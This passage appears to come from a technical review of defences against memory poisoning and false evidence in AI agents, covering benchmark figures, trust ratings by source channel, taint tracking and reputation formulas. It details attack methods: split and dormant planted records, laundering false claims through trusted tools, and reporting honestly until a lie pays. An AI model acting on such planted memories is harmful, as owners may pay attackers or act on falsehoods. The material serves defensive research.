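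| Weight memories by source reliability at retrieval | 94.0 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Combined defences | 93.8 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check removed 89% of successful direct attacks, but only 56% of split attacks and 64% of dormant ones. Gao and colleagues explain that checking a single record when it is saved can't detect harm that depends on other records or on a later situation. This explanation fits split attacks best. The judge removed about the same proportion of dormant attacks (75%) as direct ones (73%), so some dormant records do look suspicious when the agent saves them.

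Some of the apparent protection against split attacks came from incomplete retrieval. When defences checked records as they were saved, 38.6% of split attacks got into memory but failed because the agent didn't retrieve all the pieces. Those attacks are still a risk because a different question might retrieve them all. Gao and colleagues also confirmed that the planted records caused the wrong answers. When they removed the records from what the agent retrieved and asked again, 89% to 96% of the poisoned answers became correct.

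The benchmark doesn't test whether the defences would accept true corrections. Its attack-free runs contain no update that contradicts the agent's memory, so a consistency check that rejected every correction might still score about 94%. An assessor should add cases in which a supplier really has changed its bank account.

### From trial results to a level of risk

A memory attack has to pass several stages, and a high success rate at one of them can be mistaken for the overall risk. If an agent stores 60% of the planted items, retrieves 50% of those it stored, and acts on 70% of those it retrieved, the end-to-end rate is

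$$0.60\times0.50\times0.70=0.21$$

or 21%. Reporting only the last stage would give 70%. Lin and colleagues make the same point about tests in which researchers put the false memory in place themselves.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate is measured on the items that passed the previous stage. Suppose half the planted items are short notes, which the agent stores 90% of the time and retrieves 20% of the time, and half are long notes, with rates of 30% and 80%. Separate tests of storage and retrieval would give averages of 60% and 50%, the same as above. But only 21% of the items would be both stored and retrieved, rather than the 30% found by multiplying the averages, and the agent would act on about 15% of the total. It is safer to follow the same items through every stage.

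A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 400 independent trials is (1−*p*)⁴⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/400}\approx 0.0075$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.75%, and this bound applies only to the attack tested. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would expect seven or eight successes.

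Trials are often less independent than they look. MemPoison's 1,227 cases, for example, are variations on 100 basic scenarios. Smolin and Wilder found that when a model started from the same piece of reasoning several times, that shared reasoning accounted for about half the variation in its stated probabilities. If an assessor ran 20 scenarios 20 times each, and results within a scenario were correlated at 0.5, the 400 trials would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. The upper bound would then be about 7.6%, ten times the bound for 400 independent trials. An assessor usually learns more by testing new scenarios than by repeating the same ones.

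### What makes a result misleading

Testing an agent with an empty memory can make an attack look stronger than it is, as in the health-record study described earlier. The test memory should therefore contain the kinds of records the deployed agent would have, including correct entries about the claims under attack.

A language model used as a judge can distort results in either direction. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of successful attacks but also labels 5% of failed ones as successful. If it labels 10% of all attacks as successful, the true rate is about 5.9%, because (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.059. The attacker's evidence may also mislead a judge that reads it. Where possible, the assessor should check the outcome directly, for example by looking at which account the agent paid. For outcomes that need interpretation, people should check a sample of both the labelled successes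 and the labelled failures.

An agent that rejects everything looks perfectly secure unless it is also tested on benign inputs. The assessor should report the attack success rate alongside the agent's performance on ordinary tasks and its acceptance of true corrections. The last two should be measured separately because an agent can do routine work well and still fail to update on true observations.

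A fixed set of attacks usually makes a defence look better than it is, because the defender may have designed it with those attacks in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that changed the prompt's wording or layout let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones.

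These defences were against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output, so the figures don't transfer directly to false evidence. The same problem has appeared with memory, though, where the warning that Pulipaka and colleagues added to Kimi's instructions worked well until they designed an attack around it. MemPoison uses a fixed set of cases, so the attacks' 10.7% overall success rate against its combined defences may also rise if attackers adapt to them.

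### What an adaptive test adds

An adaptive test shows whether a defence still works when the attacker knows about it. The testers learn how the defence works, try an attack, and revise the attack based on the result. Nasr and colleagues used automated searches and a public competition with over 500 participants, and assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. Many outsiders have less, and someone who edits a public web page may never see how the agent responds. The assessor should therefore report how many attempts the testers made and what they could see after each one.

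Repeated attempts also create false successes. If an agent's answer changes by chance in 5% of trials, an attacker with ten tries has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one change, even if the planted text has no effect. Testers should therefore rerun the chosen attack on fresh copies of the agent and count only those results. They should also hold back some questions while developing the attack, to find out whether it works beyond the cases used to build it.

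## Setting source trust from provenance

An AI agent can judge a report by its wording or by the channel it came through. The channel is harder to fake, because the software that fetches a text can record whether it came from the owner, an internal database or a public web page, whatever the writer claims. Wording is a useful guide when the source is honest, because people tend to hedge when they are unsure, but a dishonest writer can make a false claim sound certain.

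Singh's 2026 study compares the two approaches using Nous, the memory described earlier that stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute.

### How Nous updates a belief

Nous gives each report a reliability *r*, which serves as its source trust. It multiplies the probability of the reported value by *r* and the probability of every other value by a share of the remaining 1−*r*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If there are *n* possible values and the shares are equal, the rule is

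$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{old}}(x)\times\begin{cases} r & \text{if } x \text{ is the reported value}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1-r}{n-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose Nous is tracking which database a software project uses. It gives PostgreSQL a probability of 0.80, MySQL 0.15 and "unknown" 0.05, and then reads that the project uses MySQL. If *r* is 0.8, MySQL's probability rises to 0.59 and PostgreSQL's falls to 0.39. If *r* is 0.4, MySQL's rises only to 0.19.

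The rule helps only if *r* differs between good and bad sources. Singh first ran Nous on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, with the same *r* for every report. On 385 questions, a language-model judge gave Nous a score of 69.6, compared with 72.5 for a version that just kept the latest value. Singh attributes this to LoCoMo rarely containing conflicting evidence for the update to resolve. In a synthetic test full of contradictions, Nous found the current value 67.1% of the time with a constant *r* and 100% of the time when *r* reflected how reliable each source was. Keeping the latest value scored about 74% in both versions of the test.

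### Trust based on wording

Singh then had a language model estimate *r* from the text. Words such as "maybe" lowered the estimate and words such as "confirmed" raised it. Confident statements averaged 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23.

The test had 60 invented scenarios in which people made conflicting statements about an attribute. In most of them, true statements sounded more confident than false ones. In a smaller group, Singh made the true statements hedged and the false ones firm. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

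| Method | Confidence matches truth | Confidence reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Nous, trust from wording | 100 | 0 |
| Keep the latest value | 67 | 42 |
| Keep the most frequent value | 46 | 50 |
| Language model reads every statement | 90 | 17 |

The last row suggests that the language model also judged statements by how confident they sounded, without being instructed to. An agent with no trust scores may therefore have the same weakness.

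Singh's false reports, written in an authoritative style, received an average reliability score of 0.96. Singh points out that this result was built in, since the same person wrote the reports and the scoring method. The result still shows that an attacker who controls the text controls this kind of score. The trust scores in the health-record agent failed in a similar way. Judging by wording also penalises honest sources that write cautiously, as scientists often do.

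### Capping trust by channel

Singh's solution is to give each channel a maximum level of trust:

$$r=\min(\text{provenance},\ \text{content})$$

"Provenance" is the channel's rating, and "content" is the score for wording. Hedging can lower trust, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's rating. If the defender has rated the open web at 0.2, a web page that scores 0.96 for wording gets a trust score of only 0.2.

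To test the cap, Singh simulated a belief supported by four reports from a trusted source. An attacker then sent between 1 and 50 false reports through a channel rated 0.2. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 400 trials in which the attack succeeded.

| Memory strategy | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep every report and follow the majority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
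| Trust from wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust capped by channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Singh rated the attacker's channel as highly as the trusted one, the attack succeeded every time. The protection therefore came from the channel ratings, and Bayes' rule alone provided none.

The cap also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent them through a channel rated 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% with few conflicting reports and 21% with a lot of noise.

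These results all come from synthetic tests, including a small demonstration with a coding assistant working on one repository. In that demonstration, a web source falsely claimed that the project had changed databases. The claim always misled an assistant that kept every report, but never one that used Nous. However, Nous also rejected a true correction from a low-rated channel, which the other assistant accepted.

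Singh also supplied the channel ratings, so the study doesn't show how to choose them. A reasonable starting point is to rate a channel by who can write to it. A folder that only the finance team can edit deserves a higher rating than one that accepts uploads from suppliers, even if the documents in both look the same.

### How many false reports a cap can withstand

Singh reports that the cap withstands any number of false reports if the channel's rating is 0.5 or lower, and fails above about 0.55. The update rule explains why 0.5 matters. The calculations in this part are derived from the published rule, assuming two possible values, equal starting odds and a trust of 0.9 in each of the four true reports. A defender should check these calculations against Singh's released code before relying on them.

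With two values, each false report multiplies the odds of the false value by *r*/(1−*r*). The four true reports have put the odds at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favour of the truth. The number of false reports needed to cancel them is

$$m=\frac{4\ln 9}{\ln\frac{r}{1-r}}$$

rounded up to a whole number. At *r* = 0.5, each false report multiplies the odds by 1, so no number of them is enough.

| Trust in the attacker's channel | False reports needed |
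|---|---|
| 0.50 | No number is enough |
| 0.51 | 220 |
| 0.55 | 44 |
| 0.60 | 22 |
| 0.70 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 7 |

The failure point of 0.55 is probably due to the size of Singh's test. Under these assumptions, an attack with at most 50 false reports succeeds only if *r* is above about 0.544. An attacker who can post several hundred reports could succeed at 0.51, so a defender should treat 0.5 as the limit.

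One of Singh's results doesn't fit this calculation. When trust came from wording, a single false report overturned the four true ones. If that report scored 0.96, each true report must have scored below about 0.69 under the rule. But if the true reports were that weak, 50 false reports capped at about 0.52 would have outweighed them too. Either Singh rated the true reports differently in the two tests, or the code does something more than apply the simple rule. Which of these happened is the main thing to check in the code.

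### When distrust backfires

At ratings below 0.5, the rule treats a report as evidence against what it claims. At a rating of 0.2, each false report divides the odds of the false value by 4. On this calculation, the 50 false reports in Singh's test made Nous more certain of the truth.

An attacker who knows this can weaken a true belief by asserting it. Suppose the agent correctly believes that a supplier's certificate is valid, based on the same four trusted reports. The attacker publishes seven web pages that say the same. Each page divides the odds by 4, so they fall from 6,561 to 0.4, and the agent's confidence drops to 0.29. Fact-checking wouldn't reveal the attack, because every page is true. Singh tested false reports and true corrections from the low-rated channel, but not this attack.

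The problem comes from using one number for two different judgements. A defender who rates the web at 0.2 usually means that its reports deserve little weight, but in the formula 0.2 means that they are wrong four times out of five. If that were true, each report would be evidence for the opposite claim. An attacker can choose when to lie, though, so that inference isn't safe. The same problem affects hedged statements from good sources. If the owner says "I think it's PostgreSQL" and the wording scores 0.23, the rule lowers the probability of PostgreSQL.

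The repair is to treat every report below the neutral point as neutral:

$$r=\max\bigl(0.5,\ \min(\text{provenance},\ \text{content})\bigr)$$

With this change, neither the 50 false reports nor the seven true ones would affect the belief. But a channel rated 0.5 or lower could never correct the agent, however many honest reports arrived through it. The change may recover some of the accuracy that Singh lost on true corrections, since at a rating of 0.3 a correction could make the agent believe it less. The agent would still ignore those corrections, though.

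A defender who wants the channel to have some influence could assume that it gives the true value with probability *q* and a random value otherwise. With two possible values, this gives *r* = *q* + (1−*q*)/2, so a *q* of 0.2 becomes an *r* of 0.6. Honest reports can then correct the agent, but 22 false ones can overturn four trusted reports.

### Beliefs with more than two possible values

With *n* possible values, a report is neutral when *r* is 1/*n*, because it then multiplies the probability of every value by the same amount. The neutral point is 0.33 for three values and 0.1 for ten. A rating of 0.2 therefore stops a flood of false reports on a yes-or-no question but not on a question with ten possible answers. In the second case, each false report multiplies the odds of the attacker's value against the true one by

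$$\frac{r(n-1)}{1-r}=\frac{0.2\times 9}{0.8}=2.25$$

and 22 such reports cancel four true ones at 0.9. If the memory adds a new possible value whenever somebody reports one, an attacker might also be able to lower the neutral point by reporting invented values.

The neutral point moves because the rule assumes that a source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers. An attacker instead repeats one wrong answer, the case Kawada and Kellis warn about. A safer rule assumes that all of an untrusted channel's errors could fall on the value it reports. The odds of that value against any other then change by a factor of *r*/(1−*r*) again, and the neutral point stays at 0.5 however many values there are. If a defender keeps Nous's original rule, the minimum in the repair should be 1/*n* instead of 0.5.

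### A trust score for deciding what to allow

Shi and colleagues propose a belief trust score that multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$T_B\approx t_{\text{prov}}\times t_{\text{conf}}\times t_{\text{cons}}$$

- *t*<sub>prov</sub> is the reliability of the data's origin. It is highest for system instructions and authenticated users, and lowest for unverified outside input. Internal documents and tools rank above the open internet and third-party tools.
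- *t*<sub>conf</sub> is the model's certainty, usually taken from the probabilities it gives its output.
- *t*<sub>cons</sub> measures whether the agent reaches the same conclusion when it reasons about the question several times.

None of the three scores can exceed 1, so their product, like Singh's minimum, cannot exceed the provenance score. This matters because an attacker can raise the other two. A coherent forgery may make the model more certain, and an agent that reads the same forged documents five times may reach the same wrong conclusion each time.

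Shi and colleagues use the score to decide whether an agent may act. In their example, an advertisement on a web page contains a hidden instruction to transfer money. They set provenance at 0.1 and the accuracy of reading the text at 0.9, which gives a belief trust score of 0.09. They multiply this by 0.3, their trust in the agent's plan, and divide by 1.0, the risk of a transfer. The result, 0.027, is far below their threshold of 1.5, so the system asks the user to confirm.

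They chose all of these values themselves, so the example illustrates the method without testing it. It also doesn't show that provenance made a difference. Both trust scores have a maximum of 1, so an action with a risk of 1.0 can never reach a threshold of 1.5. Even a transfer the owner requested directly would have led to the same confirmation prompt. Confirming every transfer may be sensible, but it doesn't require a trust score.

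A defender shouldn't use this score as *r* in a belief update either, because it combines judgements about the source and the model and isn't the probability that a report is correct. In the two-value rule, an *r* of 0.09 would make a report strong evidence against its own claim, dividing the claim's odds by about 10.

### When the language model weighs the sources

Most agents have no stored probabilities to update. The software can only give the model a text's origin, and the model determines how much that affects its output. The experiments described earlier suggest that models give this information too little weight. The models Guo and colleagues tested followed hints even after being told that the hints were no better than chance. Labelling notes by origin weakened Zang and colleagues' memory attack but didn't stop it.

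Models may also give weight to a source's name when an attacker supplied it. Fake papers attributed to leading venues misled Zhan and colleagues' agents in this way. A journal's name inside a document is part of the document's content, and it becomes provenance only when the software has fetched the paper from the journal or checked it against the journal's own records.

An assessor can measure how much weight a model gives to a claim's origin by showing it the same claim with different origin labels and comparing its confidence. If the claim shifts the model's log-odds by nearly the same amount whether it is labeled as coming from a public forum or from the company's own records, the labels have little effect. The defender then needs to use software outside the model to restrict what the agent can do with low-trust claims.

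### Poison relayed through a trusted tool

Channel ratings fail if an attacker can get a false claim into a channel the agent trusts. Singh simulated this by sending the false reports through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data. When the reports inherited the tool's high rating, the attack success rate went from 0% back to 100%. Security researchers call this laundering, because the claim no longer carries the low trust rating of its real source.

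Taint tracking fixes this by giving everything derived from an untrusted source the same low trust as that source. If a tool rated 0.9 passes on a claim from a web page rated 0.2, the claim is still rated 0.2. In Singh's simulation, this again reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, and the coding-assistant demonstration gave the same result. But in the simulation, the origin of each report was already known. Singh describes what taint tracking would have to do but leaves building it for real tools to future work.

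Provenance is harder to track when a system combines information from several sources. A business database may return a supplier's own figures and an employee's notes in one record, and a language model may read ten documents and write one sentence. Shi and colleagues list tracking the origin of information through a model as an unsolved research problem, since nobody has a rigorous way to prove which inputs a given output depended on.

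Until tools report their sources, a defender can give each field a tool returns its own trust rating. A hotel-booking tool may take its prices from the booking company and its descriptions from the hotels, so the descriptions should get the same rating as the hotels' own websites. If the defender can't find out who supplied a field, it is safest to assume it came from the least trusted party able to write to it.

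The simplest way to rate a derived text is to give it the lowest rating among its inputs. This is safe but makes useful material untrusted. A summary of nine internal reports and one web page would get the web page's rating, even if the page contributed nothing. After a few rounds of summarising, most of an agent's memory could have the lowest rating.

### Tracking what a memory was derived from

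*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that tries to track what each of an agent's memories was derived from, without this loss. It digitally signs each memory to prove who wrote it, and records it in a log that nobody can change undetected. It also links each memory to the earlier memories and documents that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it.

A signature isn't enough because an agent can honestly sign a false claim. If it summarizes an attacker's web page, the summary carries the agent's valid signature. The provenance links are meant to show that the summary came from the page.

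Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the earlier item influenced the new one. Each item also has a label from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. A new memory *c* takes the worst label among the parents *p* whose links are stronger than a threshold τ:

$$\text{label}(c)=\max_{p}\ \mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c)>\tau\,]\times\text{label}(p)$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the link's strength is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of steps as long as every link is above the threshold. The proof does not cover whether the system will record and weigh the links correctly.

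The simplest setting gives every item in the context a weight of 1, so any untrusted item taints the result. A more selective setting uses a second language model to score each item's influence, which requires an extra model call whenever the agent saves something. With an open-weight model, the system can instead measure the model's attention to each item.

MemLineage uses the labels to restrict actions and doesn't lower the agent's confidence in a claim. The agent can still recall an untrusted memory and use it to answer a question, but it can't use the memory to justify a sensitive action such as sending money. This keeps outside information available, but the agent can repeat a false claim to its owner, who may act on it.

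Ouyang and Hou tested three memory attacks in a simulation with scripted behaviour and no live language model. Checking signatures alone stopped only the attack whose author had no registered key. MemLineage stopped all three, including one in which the agent summarised outside text into a new memory. These results confirm that the rules work as designed when the links are right, but give little evidence of how often a real attack would succeed.

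Some small tests also used live models. The agent summarised an outside document into memory in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the attacker's action in 25% of 20 trials. With MemLineage, the action never went through, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16%. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, with or without the defence, so its results provide no evidence about whether the defence works.

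MemLineage can also check each part of an action separately. Suppose an agent is about to pay a trusted bill but also has an untrusted note in its context. A rule that distrusts the whole context blocks the payment. MemLineage can allow it if the recipient and the amount came from the bill. If the recipient came from the note, MemLineage can replace it with the one on the bill. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, distrusting the whole context blocked every legitimate action. Checking each part separately let nine of them complete and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

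### How derivation tracking fails

Ouyang and Hou also tested ways around their own defence, and found three that worked under the default settings:

- The agent saves a memory without recording the untrusted document it came from. With no parent to inherit from, the memory counts as trusted.
- The untrusted document's link is weak. With a threshold of 0.3, a link of 0.5 passed on the untrusted label, but a link of 0.2 did not.
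- The claim passes through a long chain of summaries, and the scores for influence fall at each step.

The weak-link failure matters because a source with little influence can still be dangerous. If a long summary takes only one account number from an untrusted page, a judge could reasonably give that page a low score, but the account number may be the only part an attacker cares about.

For long chains, Ouyang and Hou used a scripted judge whose score began at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step:

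$$w_k=0.9\times0.7^{\,k-1}$$

The scores for the first five steps are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the memory keeps its untrusted label for four steps and loses it at the fifth, after which it counts as fully trusted. A defender who tested only one round of summarising would miss this loss. A lower threshold keeps the label for longer but spreads it to more harmless memories.

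The system has stricter settings that stop all three attacks. One counts every recorded link to an untrusted item, however weak, and another lowers the threshold for long chains. Neither blocked any of the four harmless tasks in the tests. The third blocks sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent. It also blocked one of the harmless tasks, in which the user had saved an instruction directly. With this setting on, the owner would have to confirm such instructions again, which seems worthwhile for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

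None of these settings helps if the first label is wrong. MemLineage starts tracking a claim only once it reaches the agent, so if a trusted tool had already taken in the attacker's data, the record begins with the tool. In the payment tests with live models, Ouyang and Hou took the trusted bill details from the benchmark's correct answers in place of authenticated bank records. A real deployment would need the bank or billing system to supply those details in a form the agent's software could verify.

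## Learning source trust from a track record

If a careful supplier and a careless one upload files to the same folder, both get the same channel rating. An agent can tell them apart by recording how often each source's reports turn out to be right and adjusting its trust in that source to match, up to the channel's limit.

### The beta reputation formula

The usual formula for this comes from online markets, where Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used it to rate traders from feedback on their past deals. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives a simple version, which for an agent's sources becomes

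$$r=\frac{\text{correct}+1}{\text{total}+2}$$

The added numbers act as one imaginary correct report and one imaginary wrong one, so a new source starts with a trust of 0.5 and a short perfect record doesn't lead to complete trust. For a claim that is either true or false, one report from the source multiplies the odds by (correct + 1)/(wrong + 1).

| Source's record | Trust | One report multiplies the odds by |
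|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 correct | 0.80 | 4 |
| 20 correct | 0.95 | 21 |
| 20 correct, then 5 detected lies | 0.78 | 3.5 |
| 20 correct, then 5 lies recorded as correct | 0.96 | 26 |
| 20 correct, then 1 detected lie counted as ten errors | 0.66 | 1.9 |

A source that tells five lies after twenty correct reports still has a trust score of 0.78, and the score drops even that far only if somebody notices the lies. If the agent counts every report that nobody has disproved as correct, undetected lies raise the source's trust score. If it checks a random fifth of all reports, it has a 33% chance of checking none of the five lies.

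A defender can count each detected lie as ten errors, so that a single lie lowers trust to 0.66. But a lie and an honest mistake look the same in the record, so the rule also penalizes honest sources. An honest source that is right 95% of the time would settle at a trust of about 0.66, and one that is right 90% of the time would settle at 0.47, just below the neutral point. An attacker could also discredit an honest source by feeding it one false figure and waiting for it to pass the figure on. The heavier penalty therefore makes sense only when there is separate evidence that the source meant to deceive.

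### Being accurate until a lie pays

The formula assumes that a source will be about as accurate in the future as it was in the past. An attacker can exploit this by reporting accurately until a lie would gain them enough, and then lying. Twenty accurate reports on matters anyone can look up take very little effort, and after them a single false report can raise an agent's confidence in a false claim from 0.10 to 0.70.

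Jøsang and Ismail describe an eBay case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other favourably. Their ratings gave no sign of the fraud, but the buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

The beta system can make this attack harder by weighting each report by the value of the transaction. If twenty trivial reports count for a tenth each, they raise trust to 0.75 instead of 0.95, and the attacker has to be right about more important things to gain more trust.

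Jøsang and Ismail also include a forgetting factor, which shrinks the old record each time a new report arrives. With a factor of 0.9, twenty correct reports earn a trust of 0.91, and five detected lies then lower it to 0.55, compared with 0.78 without forgetting. But the lies fade from the record too, so after twenty more correct reports trust is back at 0.87, about the same as without forgetting. An attacker can therefore alternate between honest and dishonest periods, a tactic called strategic oscillation. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists a system called TrustGuard that addresses it. Forgetting also doesn't protect against the first lie, and an attacker may need only one.

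### Abandoning a spoiled identity

A source with a bad record can come back under a new name. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls this whitewashing. Such (2013), in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, notes that other researchers call it the change of identities problem.

Under the beta formula, a source caught lying can soon earn more trust by starting over with a new name. A source with twenty correct reports and five detected lies multiplies the odds by 3.5, while a new one with three correct reports multiplies them by 4. Harsher penalties for lying make the switch more attractive. If one lie counts as ten errors, a new identity overtakes the old one with its first correct report.

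Sporas, an older reputation system, gives newcomers the minimum reputation so that no one gains by changing identity. A defender could get a similar effect by starting each new source with ten imaginary errors instead of one and ignoring it until it has been right at least ten times, but honest newcomers would have to wait just as long. It may be better to attach the record to something hard to replace, such as a registered company, than to an account name. Doing so also makes it harder for an attacker to build good records for several Sybil identities at once.

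### Betraying an accomplice to look honest

Li and colleagues give an example from the party game Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out the wolves hidden among the players. Wolf A accuses its partner, wolf B, and the players vote B out. Because A helped eliminate a wolf, the villagers conclude that A is on their side. A's accusation was true, so checking it would only have made A look better.

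Similarly, an attacker who runs two websites could use one to expose false claims on the other. How much trust this should earn depends on how often a dishonest source would do it. If an honest player would accuse B 40% of the time and a fellow wolf 20% of the time, the accusation only doubles the odds that A is honest. If wolves learn that the trick works, they will use it more often, making the accusation even weaker evidence.

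Li and colleagues give this as an illustration and don't test it on agents. The beta formula limits the damage because it counts a true accusation as only one correct report. An agent should not add a bonus for exposing a liar, especially where creating a new accomplice takes no money or effort.

### Judging a source by what the agent already believes

An agent often can't check a report soon after it arrives. It may then judge the source by how well the report fits what the agent already believes. Bayes' rule allows this, and the agent can use it to update both its belief and its trust in the source from a single report.

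Suppose a source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case it reports at random. The agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. An attacker has already planted a false belief, so the agent gives the truth a confidence of only 0.1. The source now reports the truth, and the agent reasons as follows:

1. A reliable source would make this report only if the claim were true, which the agent thinks has a probability of 0.1.
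2. An unreliable source would make it with probability 0.5.
3. Multiplying each figure by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.05 and 0.25.
4. The probability that the source is reliable is therefore 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 0.17.

If the source had repeated the falsehood, the first figure would have been 0.9 and the result 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) = 0.64. The agent would therefore trust a source that repeated the attacker's claim much more than one that told the truth.

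These figures are probabilities that the source is reliable. Since an unreliable source is still right half the time, they correspond to *r* = 0.58 and *r* = 0.82. On the next true-or-false question, even on another subject, a report from the honest source would multiply the odds by 1.4, and one from the other source by 4.6.

The honest report raises the agent's confidence in the truth from 0.10 to 0.25. The effect of later reports depends on what the agent saves. In the table, the honest source makes several fresh observations and reports the truth each time. One agent keeps all the reports and calculates belief and trust together from them. The other saves a trust score after each report and uses that score to weigh the next one.

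| True reports | Keeps reports: trust | Keeps reports: confidence in truth | Saves scores: trust | Saves scores: confidence in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The agent that keeps the reports recovers, because a source that answers at random is unlikely to give the same answer four times. The agent that saves only scores uses its planted false belief to lower its trust in the source, then uses that lower trust to discount the source's evidence against the belief. It needs fourteen true reports before its confidence in the truth passes one half.

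The planted belief can grow stronger even when the evidence is balanced. Suppose an honest source and an attacker each start with a trust of 0.5 and alternate until each has reported twice, with the honest source going first. Their reports cancel out, so confidence in the truth should stay at 0.10, but in the agent that saves scores it falls to 0.04.

### When plausibility is a fair test

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out this kind of joint update in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, and Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed a related model. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* explains that in both models, a source's reliability affects how much its message counts, and the message is also evidence about the source's reliability. For example, if someone says the Earth is flat, listeners have a reason to doubt that person's other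 claims.

This is rational when the agent's own beliefs are sound. Suppose that claims the agent believes with probability 0.9 are true nine times out of ten. After one report on such a claim, the agent's trust would average 0.60 for a reliable source and 0.40 for a random one, so it would begin to tell them apart without checking anything. If the claim were a planted falsehood, trust would end at 0.17 for the reliable source, an average of 0.40 for the random one and 0.64 for the attacker. The attacker chooses which belief to plant, so even an agent whose beliefs are accurate overall can rank its sources in exactly the wrong order.

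The two models differ on what makes a source unreliable. For Bovens and Hartmann, an unreliable source's reports are unrelated to the truth, as in the example above. Olsson's model also allows for a source that is wrong more often than it is right, which can make a planted belief more harmful. If a source of unknown accuracy makes a true report that the agent considers 10% likely, the beta formula counts it as a tenth of a correct report, and trust falls to (0.1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.37. An agent that saved this score would treat the source's next true report as evidence for the falsehood, and its confidence in the truth would fall from 0.10 to 0.06. A minimum trust score of 0.5, as for channel ratings, prevents this, but the agent then ignores the source.

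There is some evidence that people judge sources as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, participants at first lowered their trust in a source that reported something unlikely. They explain that the model predicts a U-shaped path in certain circumstances, like the fall and recovery of trust in the agent that keeps its reports. Whether an agent should do the same is a separate question. Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow compared the two models in simulations and found surprising similarities, but concluded that important questions about how to judge sources arguably remain open.

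### Tests in current systems

Some systems judge each source by whether other sources agree with it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) has a model answer a set of questions using each source's documents separately. The system takes a vote on each question and scores each source by how often its answer matched the winning one. It then repeats the vote, giving more weight to sources with better scores, until the scores settle.

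Hwang and colleagues tried this on real claims by two politicians and posts by a breaking-news account on X, using Google News for the cross-checks. The last column shows how often the system was right about individual claims.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Reliability by fact-check | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
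| News account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates are fairly close, but news coverage of a politician's claims may include the fact-checkers' own verdicts, which would make this test easier than most. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised subjects, where there is little to cross-check against. The method also updates its scores only periodically, so if someone hacks a trusted account, the account keeps its old score until the next update.

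Cross-checking also fails if most sources repeat the same falsehood. Those sources win the first vote and receive the best scores, so they have even more weight in the next vote. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes the same flaw in a filter for unfair ratings. If most raters are dishonest, the filter removes the honest ones.

A language model can judge the outcomes instead. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) had a judge score a team's answer and each agent's contribution to it, then raised or lowered the agents' credibility. Each team had two honest agents and three told to introduce subtle errors. Weighting the agents by credibility improved accuracy in nearly every test, for example from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5 agents on school maths problems. But a simple majority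 vote was even more accurate on those problems.

The results also depended heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2, accuracy on the maths problems fell by 54%. On programming tasks, which GPT-4o mini had trouble grading, the credibility scores brought no improvement.

In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) use a model's attention to detect faults in messages between agents. Attention is the set of internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the model's output. They built a dataset of over 20,000 messages, each with one fault or none. The faults were falsehood, bad logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor writing. They trained a simple classifier to recognise each fault from the attention pattern.

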